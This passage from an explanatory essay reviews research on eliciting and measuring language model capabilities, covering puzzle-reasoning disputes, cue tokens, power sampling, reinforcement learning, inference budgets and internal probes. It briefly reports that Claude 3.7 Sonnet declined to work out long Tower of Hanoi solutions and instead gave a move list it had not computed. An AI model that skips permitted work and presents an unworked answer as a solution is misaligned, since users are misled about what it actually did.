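- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line must swap sides by sliding or jumping, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
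- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 attempts from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to roughly zero. As they approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

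#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply to Apple's paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen's later explanation that he had meant it as obvious satire, and the news site The Decoder reports that he called it a joke filled with errors. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used this against the models' defenders, writing in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that the facts were not on their side. One of Lawsen's objections was nevertheless correct. Apple's River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and the models received zero for not solving them.

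Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write down their moves, or stopped early because they expected to run out. This explains less than it seems to. The figures below use Lawsen's own estimate of about ten tokens per move. The last column shows the chance of a perfect solution for an imaginary model that gets each move right 99% of the time.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no error |
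|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0% |

The limit of 64,000 tokens makes a solution impossible only with 13 or more disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. In a revision, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the tests with more than 12 disks and noted that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

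The machine learning researcher Lawrence Chan repeated part of the experiment and read the outputs. Chan (2025) reports in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* that from nine disks onwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand. It then gave the correct general method and a wrong list of moves that it had not worked out. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, such a list may not count as an attempt at the puzzle. Not working out the moves could also be an ordinary explanation for the shorter chains of thought, but it doesn't explain the errors with seven or eight disks.

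The last column of the table suggests another cause. A small, constant error rate per move produces a sudden collapse because each added disk doubles the number of moves. The imaginary model is equally accurate on every move, but it solves five disks most of the time and nine disks almost never. So a sharp fall in the score isn't a sign that the model has stopped reasoning at that point.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that random slips were not the main cause. They ran one model, DeepSeek-R1, at temperature 0, and it still collapsed. This is a fair answer to the claim that random sampling causes the errors, but a model can make mistakes without randomness. The test also illustrated Gwern's point, because anyone who tested R1 only at temperature 0 would have badly underestimated it. In Blocks World, R1 collapsed at four blocks with temperature 0, but not until 30 with ordinary sampling.

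Their strongest remaining evidence was River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. Most of the models failed this puzzle too, and neither the length of the output nor a slow build-up of errors can easily explain that.

#### By hand or by program

Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, rather than list its 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Chan argues that somebody who understands the puzzle would also write a program, and admits that he could not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

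Shojaee and colleagues refuse to count such programs. The solutions are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model could recite one without understanding it. They compare a model that writes a program to a student who wants to use software in a mathematics exam meant to test integration by hand. The possibility of recitation is a good reason not to treat the program as proof of reasoning, but failing to list a thousand moves still doesn't prove that the models cannot reason. The experiment measured how reliably a model writes out every step of a long procedure, which is a real ability but a much narrower one than the paper's title suggests.

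#### Later experiments

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both main replies on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked it for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the current position, so it never had to write a long answer. It still failed at around eight disks, so the limit on output was not the whole explanation. Two copies working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

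In River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably brought 100 pairs across in a boat for four when given only solvable puzzles. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the case that Shojaee and colleagues had relied on. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the earlier failure with three pairs was specific to particular models.

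A few months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved a Tower of Hanoi with more than a million moves. They gave each move to a separate call of a language model, which saw only what it needed for that move. For every move they drew answers until one was k votes ahead of any other, and they threw away answers with warning signs such as a wrong format. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

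p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 99% and a lead of three votes, a 20-disk puzzle of 1,048,575 moves has about a 34% chance of being free of errors. With a lead of four, the chance is about 99%. Fairly small models without special training in reasoning were good enough. The researchers had divided the task into single moves themselves, so the whole system deserves credit for the success, and a single model writing one long answer would still fail. But the success shows that the models already had the ability to make the right move, and that the collapse came from errors adding up.

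Results from 2026 are mixed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro solved Blocks World problems and that its thinking grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan, with no sign of the earlier decline in effort. But in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again found that accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than half.

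Utsho and colleagues give a formula for how errors add up, which implies that a model equally accurate at every step would still collapse suddenly as puzzles grow. Yet they assume that real reasoning would decline gradually, and so they take a sudden collapse as a sign of shallow pattern matching. Their results are good evidence that these models could not reliably solve large puzzles in a single answer, but much weaker evidence of why they failed.

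### When repeated failure is good evidence

If a defender can always blame the prompt, the settings or the output limit, a claim that an AI has some ability may seem impossible to test, because no result could count against it. Millière and Buckner (2024) take this worry seriously in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*. They note that psychologists routinely excuse human errors as lapses of memory or attention, and seldom provide independent evidence for the excuse. Without such evidence, people can use an excuse to defend any theory against any result.

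We can test an excuse for a model's failure by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the model then succeeds. The puzzle dispute shows that this works in practice. Some people blamed impossible puzzles and predicted that models would do well on solvable ones, which Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did. Others blamed long outputs, but asking for a few moves at a time did not solve the problem. Proposing yet another obstacle, without any sign that it exists, gives no reason to believe that the model has the ability.

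Repeated failure is good evidence that a model lacks an ability when the tester has tried to make it succeed. The attempts should differ in wording, format and settings, so that no single flaw can spoil them all. The tester should also have read some of the outputs, since the score is zero whether the model made a mistake, declined the task or was given a puzzle with no solution.

Failing a test is much stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model succeeds at a closely matched task. A model that correctly lists the 31 moves for the five-disk Tower of Hanoi has evidently understood the rules and the format, so misunderstanding them can't explain why it fails with eight disks. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language by the same logic, so that an inability to speak couldn't explain a failure to learn language. When a model is compared with people, both should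 get the same instructions and practice.

Claims about what language models can *never* do need stronger evidence. Chan asks for a mathematical proof or a strong trend across many realistic tasks, together with a reason why researchers will not overcome the limit. He recalls that GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, could barely string sentences together in 2019, and that six years later models often completed programming tasks that take a person an hour. Even a thorough record of GPT-2's failures would not have been evidence about later models.

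## How much more can the same model do under better test conditions?

Testers choose the prompt, the sampling method, the tools and the number of tokens the model may use. Elicitation means trying to bring out what a model can do by improving these conditions or by training it further. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under ordinary conditions and its score after good elicitation. In an early example from 2022, researchers found that models solved more problems if the prompt included "Let's think step by step".

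### Two tokens at the start of an answer

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that an even smaller change can have a large effect. They wrote the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model continue. Olmo-3-7B, a base model with about seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), solved 42% of the competition problems in the benchmark MATH-500 with one attempt at each. When its answers began with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", it solved 78%. A version of Olmo that had gone through reinforcement learning solved 75%. Qwen3-14B improved from 72% to 87% when its answers began with "Alright" and a comma. The cues also helped on three other mathematics benchmarks, and they improved Olmo's programming but not Qwen's.

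The two tokens say nothing about the problem and are the same for every problem. The researchers didn't need the correct answers to find them either:

1. They ranked possible openings by how likely the model was to write them itself, averaged over 100 training problems, and kept the top 20.
2. For each opening, they drew 16 answers to each of 30 problems.
3. They dropped openings that often led to no answer at all, and chose the one whose 16 answers agreed with each other most.

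On Olmo, this method found a cue within 1.1 percentage points of the best of 500 openings.

The cue also made Olmo's answers longer, from 4,800 tokens on average to 6,700, so the extra computation might have explained the gain. But Wang and colleagues found that some other openings produced answers about twice as long as the cue did, yet scored lower than using no cue. When they cut all answers off at the same length, the cue still gave better results at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

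The explanation seems to lie in the training data. In a late stage of Olmo's training, "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. To test whether this caused the effect, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated the training stage. Before the change, the model scored 2.4% on MATH-500 when its answers started with "Chicken". After the change, it scored 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay" in the retrained model. Both scores are lower than the original 78% because this training run was much shorter. In a similar experiment with "step by step", the instruction "Think duck duck goose" became about as effective as "Think step by step".

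These results apply to base models whose training data contained many such examples. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B. Reinforcement learning also leaves less for a cue to add, because it raised the probability of the favoured opening from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen.

### Power sampling

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) obtained similar gains without a cue or any training. They changed only how the software draws an answer from the model's probabilities.

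The probability p of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Karan and Du's method, power sampling, is designed to draw each answer with probability proportional to p^α, with α = 4. If one answer is twice as probable as another, it becomes 2^4 = 16 times as likely to be drawn.

Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of one token at a time, while power sampling sharpens the choice between whole answers. Suppose an answer consists of two tokens, and the model gives AB a probability of 40%, BA 30% and BB 30%. AB is the most probable answer, although 60% of answers start with B. At a temperature of 1/4, the software weights the first token by 0.4^4 for A and 0.6^4 for B, so it starts with B about 84% of the time. Power sampling with the same exponent weights whole answers, by 0.4^4 for AB and 0.3^4 for each of the others, so it chooses AB about 61% of the time.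 In a mathematics problem, B might be a natural first step that leads only to doubtful second steps.

No computer can list every possible long answer, so the method approximates this distribution:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The software accepts the new version with probability min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)]), where q is the chance that a rewrite from that position would produce the version in question. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
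4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times, then moves on to the next block.

This procedure doesn't check whether the answer is right. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one final answer. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
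| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, expert science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Lowering the temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen gained on MATH-500, so power sampling contributed much less than a comparison with ordinary sampling suggests. Power sampling's large lead over reinforcement learning on Phi's programming score is also weak evidence, because the training had made Phi worse. But power sampling beat low temperature in every row, which means the models' own probabilities contained information about good answers that ordinary sampling didn't use.

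The method generates almost nine times as many tokens as a normal answer. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made it up to 12.6 times faster by rewriting mainly at points where the model is uncertain about the next token. Accuracy was similar or better in most cases.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If two tokens or a different sampling rule can do almost as much as reinforcement learning, the training may mostly make existing abilities more likely to appear. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics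 benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

The researchers also measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. The base model predicted the trained model's answers about as well as it predicted its own more typical answers. This suggests that it could have written them, but the check used only two problems. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning on very hard problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of 25 school-level problems, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning behind it.

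Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually produce a right answer. But their argument relies on base models succeeding within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to run in practice.

Critics dispute what the crossing curves mean. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also correct. On that measure, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

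Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the totals hide real gains. In their training runs, the model made eight attempts at each problem per round. If even one succeeds, the estimated chance per attempt is 1/8, which already makes pass@256 practically 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise this figure, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model solves fewer problems elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number went from solved to unsolved. Some of the new successes may be luck, because a model with a 0.2% chance per attempt fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Their second experiment is more convincing. When they trained only on problems without a single success, the model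 solved more of the difficult benchmark problems within 256 attempts than the base model had. They also found that part of the usual gain comes from learning to present answers in the format the scoring program expects, so that part reflects little new ability.

The clearest counterexample is in *RL Grokking Recipe*, for which Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language for puzzles about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, so the solutions could not have been in any training data. A model with four billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't help, because the model produced none. The researchers began instead by rewarding programs for each test case they passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 further training steps, the model still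 solved less than 1% of the puzzles, but its success rate then rose sharply and ended at 100%.

Sun and colleagues had to design the rewards carefully, and in their other experiments models still did badly on problems that needed an unfamiliar kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics, where reinforcement learning improved the skills the models practised but left accuracy close to zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

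Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained tiny models from scratch on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. On problems of that size, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not the share solved within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised the share of harder problems solved within 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points. An answer counted only if every step was right, so luck cannot explain the gain. Training on problems that were far too hard for the model did not help.

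Later work has not settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 patterns of internal activity, linked to reasoning, that appeared only during reinforcement learning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes which outputs a model tends to produce but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), reinforcement learning added nothing on pure reasoning but let a model with a search tool answer more questions that required a chain of look-ups. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), attributes many of the apparent conflicts to differences in how well the base model already suits the task.

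Zhang and colleagues' explanation fits most of this evidence. On familiar kinds of problem, reinforcement learning mainly makes existing ability reliable, so a base model's ordinary score greatly understates what it can do after a little further work. On problems slightly too hard for the base model, the training can add ability. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and fairly short training, so they are weak evidence of how much the far larger training runs behind frontier models add.

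### More tokens and more attempts

Frontier models have already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so adding a special phrase to the prompt is unlikely to help them much. The amount of computation they are allowed to use on a task matters more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how this affected the performance of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks.

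The main experiment tested three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series on five benchmarks. Each model had a budget of between 5 and 30 million tokens per task. When its working text became too long, it continued from a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a run ended once three in a row were essentially the same. In one condition, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right (or given a partial score in medicine). In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. The table shows the models' average gain in points when their budget grew from the usual limit to the new one.

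| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
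| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Extra tokens did little for the two software benchmarks, where the usual limits were already generous. HealthBench scores also barely changed, even with a budget more than 600 times as large. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or the scoring may not have captured further improvement. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems. Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

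The other two benchmarks tested hacking, always with feedback. On a set of 71 exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two were the oldest model, which had stalled early in the attack, and the newest, which had completed most of it.

Fixed budgets can understate what newer models can do more than they understate older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. Newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark in this part of the analysis, often harder ones, and on most benchmarks they solved them more consistently. An evaluator who stops every model at the same low limit would miss some of this progress. The pattern holds for long runs, but newer models gained less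 than older ones from splitting the same budget among ten separate runs, partly because they needed fewer fresh starts.

### Are test scores lower bounds?

Better test conditions often raise scores, so a model may be capable of tasks it failed. But a score is a lower bound on capability only if the successes it counts are real, which depends on how the evaluator scored them.

McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission in a run was correct, even when the model later replaced it with a wrong one, so their curves could not fall as the budget grew. When they counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found good answers and then replaced them with worse ones. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro. A user who takes the model's final answer may therefore see a lower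 success rate than the one reported.

Extra help can also make a model do worse. Wang and colleagues found that inserting "Okay" in the first or second paragraph of Olmo's answer nearly doubled its accuracy, but inserting it in the third to sixth lowered accuracy from 38% to between 23% and 30%.

Even when a score is a true lower bound on a model's ability, it doesn't show how much higher that ability is. Better test conditions raised Olmo's score on MATH-500 by 36 points, but frontier models gained almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro when their budget nearly doubled. So adding a standard amount to every score can't correct for poor elicitation. A score that stops rising as the budget grows isn't an upper bound either, because another tool or method might still raise it.

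### Whose ability is it?

Some kinds of help supply part of the ability they appear to reveal. Suppose a program that guesses at random takes a multiple-choice test with four options per question. If someone tells it after each guess whether it was right, and it never repeats a guess, it will get every question right within four tries, because the feedback gives it the answers.

McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so their models had to produce the right answers themselves. Resubmitting answers still helped more with feedback, adding 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not. The larger gain is a fair measure of ability only if the user can also check answers.

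At the other extreme, a cue such as "Okay" carries no information about the problem and has no effect on a model without the right associations, so the resulting success reflects the model's own ability. Success with power sampling does too, because the method relies entirely on the model's own probabilities, although the software adds computation.

A harness that organises a search is harder to judge. In the million-move Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the model chose single moves while the software kept track of the puzzle. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) asked whether a model could learn to do the harness's part too. Their theoretical example is a map of one-way roads. The model only answers whether a road leads directly from one town to another. The harness keeps a list of the towns it has reached and asks about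 the next ones until it reaches the destination or runs out of roads. Gai and colleagues prove that, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no model with a fixed number of processing layers and a very short chain of thought can tell for every map whether a route exists. In this case the harness adds computing power that the model lacks, even though each question it asks the model is trivial.

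They found a similar gap in practice. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 43.6% on competition mathematics inside a harness that called it 85 times to propose and combine solutions. They then trained the same model on transcripts of these runs to do all the work in one answer, but it levelled off at about 36%. A model with four billion parameters closed the gap after the same training. In a separate experiment with arithmetic, a longer chain of thought was enough for a small model to match a harness. A model may therefore need a harness to do something that a slightly larger model, or the same model with a longer chain of thought, can do without one.

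## Do models know more than they say?

The evidence so far has come mostly from what models produce. If a model's internal numbers are public, researchers can examine those too. To find out whether a model can tell good English from bad, for example, they can look in three places.

- *The answer.* Researchers ask the model which of two sentences is better English.
- *The probabilities.* They calculate which of the two sentences the model would be more likely to write.
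- *The internal states.* A model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from these numbers whether a sentence is grammatical.

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) compares direct questions, probabilities and probes in models with seven or eight billion parameters. On syntax, the models scored 56.1% when asked directly, while guessing would score about 50%. Probes scored 97%, and the probabilities scored in between. Training the models as assistants improved their answers about grammar but hardly changed the probes' scores.

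### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Hu and Levy (2023) made the difference between the first two places well known in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They tested six models, the newest a version of GPT-3.5. In one experiment they compared the probabilities the models gave to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also showed the models both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was better. Reading the probabilities avoids the task demands that such a question adds.

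The probabilities nearly always scored at least as well as the answers. The two agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a model may have learned a rule of language even if it answers questions about the rule wrongly. They suggested treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers as performance.

For newer and larger models, asking the model directly now works better than measuring the probabilities it assigns to text. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 models on grammar. Probabilities gave better results for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but asking gave better results for larger ones. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that asking worked better in nearly all its tests of inferences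 such as understanding "some" to mean "not all".

Even so, a model's answers about grammar agree only weakly with its probabilities. Song and colleagues measured agreement of about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model. A large model can therefore answer questions about grammar well without reporting on the knowledge it uses to write sentences.

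### Right answers that never appear

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models also hold facts that neither their answers nor their probabilities reveal. They first needed a definition of knowledge that works for both probabilities and internal states. Take a question, a list of plausible answers and some method of scoring them. Pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge, according to that method, is

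K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one. A model has hidden knowledge if scores based on its internal states give a clearly higher K than any scores based on its probabilities.

One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. The table shows the scores for six answers from the model Gemma-2-9B. Two are correct and four are wrong, so there are eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

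| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

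"Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are both correct. When answers are ranked by how likely the model is to write them, "Volvo" comes above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" comes above none, so three of the eight pairs are in the right order. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, but it gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct, slightly more than it gives "BMW Group". K measures only the order, so it can be perfect even when the probe gives a correct answer a low probability.

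Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, topics they chose because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another model mark them. If the reference answer was not among them, the researchers added it by hand. They trained the probe on 2,000 separate questions that the model could answer, each paired with one right and one wrong answer.

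For every model and every topic, the probe gave a higher K than the best of three probability-based scores. The average relative gap was 40%, which would be the difference between ranking 50% and 70% of pairs correctly. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it. More attempts would help little with such questions, even with a perfect way of choosing among the answers.

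The practical benefit was much smaller than the gap in K. When the models chose the most likely token at each step, they answered correctly 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised this to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% only when the researchers made sure the right answer was on the list.

### Is the knowledge really hidden?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right 50% of the time. But a probe gave a randomly chosen valid conclusion a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one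 96% of the time.

The probe was largely unnecessary, because the model's output probabilities also favoured "yes" over "no" more strongly when the conclusion was valid. This difference alone ranked 89% of such pairs correctly. The model's overall bias towards "yes" was so strong that it never answered "no". When the researchers required a stronger preference before counting the answer as "yes", accuracy rose to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In a model with eight billion parameters, the probe ranked 99% of pairs correctly and the probabilities 98%, so the probe added very little.

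This doesn't explain away the results Gekhman and colleagues report in *Inside-Out*, because their measure compares answers to the same question, so a general leaning towards "yes" would not lower a model's score. But Villuri and colleagues raise a second problem that might affect those results. When models write their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text can predict correctness at least as well as a probe. In the *Inside-Out* experiment, the right answers used to train the probe and the answers the researchers added by hand all matched the reference wording exactly. The probe may therefore have succeeded partly by recognising a style of wording.

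#### What the probe learns

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn to do a task that the model itself doesn't do. To check for this, He and colleagues replaced the internal states with random numbers, using the same numbers whenever a sentence was repeated. They then reduced the probe's score on the real states according to how well it did on the random numbers. A score of 90% would fall to 72% if the probe reached 60% with random numbers. This method can detect a probe that exploits repeated sentences, but not one that works out grammar from information about the words, because random numbers contain no such information.

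A harder test is to train the probe on one kind of material and use it on another. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes on ordinary English sentences and copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probes did better than the models' probabilities at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in English tests written by people, and generally did so in other languages too. On Swedish sentence pairs, the probe for Gemma-2-9B ranked 83% correctly, compared with 66% for the model's probabilities. A probe that had only learned to spot scrambled English would be unlikely to improve results in Swedish. The probes did worse than the probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so they had picked up something closer to grammar than to general likelihood.

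The *Inside-Out* probe also could not have learned the tested facts from its training questions, because the researchers had removed the overlap between the two. Any information it used about Volvo buses must have come from the model or from the wording of the answers.

#### Recognising an answer and producing it

A student may pick the right name from a list but be unable to recall it in an oral exam. The probe also had the easier task, because the researchers supplied the right answer whenever the model had not produced it. In those cases the model has information that distinguishes the right answer from wrong ones. But the model isn't capable of answering the question unless some practical method can get it to produce the answer.

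Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that such methods often exist. Their study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models without using probes. It used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply the missing name after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions without the passage. Two of these questions reversed the fact, for example by naming the club and asking for the band.

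GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they could not recall 25–33% of them. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. Still, the pattern of errors suggests a real problem with recall. The models did worse when a question reversed the direction of the original text, but not when they could choose from several answers. When they could reason first, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly.

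Calderon and colleagues therefore suggest that knowledge that seems detectable only inside a model may often be knowledge the model can express in the right context. Their results are more direct evidence about frontier models than those of *Inside-Out*, which come from much smaller models. They also mean that a wrong answer to a short factual question is weak evidence about whether a frontier model has stored the fact.

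### Planning a rhyme

Internal states can also reveal steps that a finished answer doesn't show. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and ended the second line with "rabbit". Researchers at Anthropic had guessed that the model wrote such lines word by word without much forethought.

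The researchers found internal patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. To test whether the model used these patterns, they suppressed the one for "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted patterns for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, a line that had ended in "night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

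These interventions are much better evidence than a probe alone, because they show that the pattern affects what the model writes. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how misleading a probe can be without such a test. They looked for the upcoming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, and probes could read it there in the largest model of each family. They then replaced the internal state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, because these models kept relying on the last word of the first line and made little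 use of the information at the line break.

The other models may still be able to plan, since a plan could be elsewhere in the model. A better sign of planning is that changing the intended rhyme also changes the words leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports this effect across many models and calls such planning universal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found the effect in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, the words changed no more than they would from random sampling. It is therefore unsettled how small a model can be and still plan.

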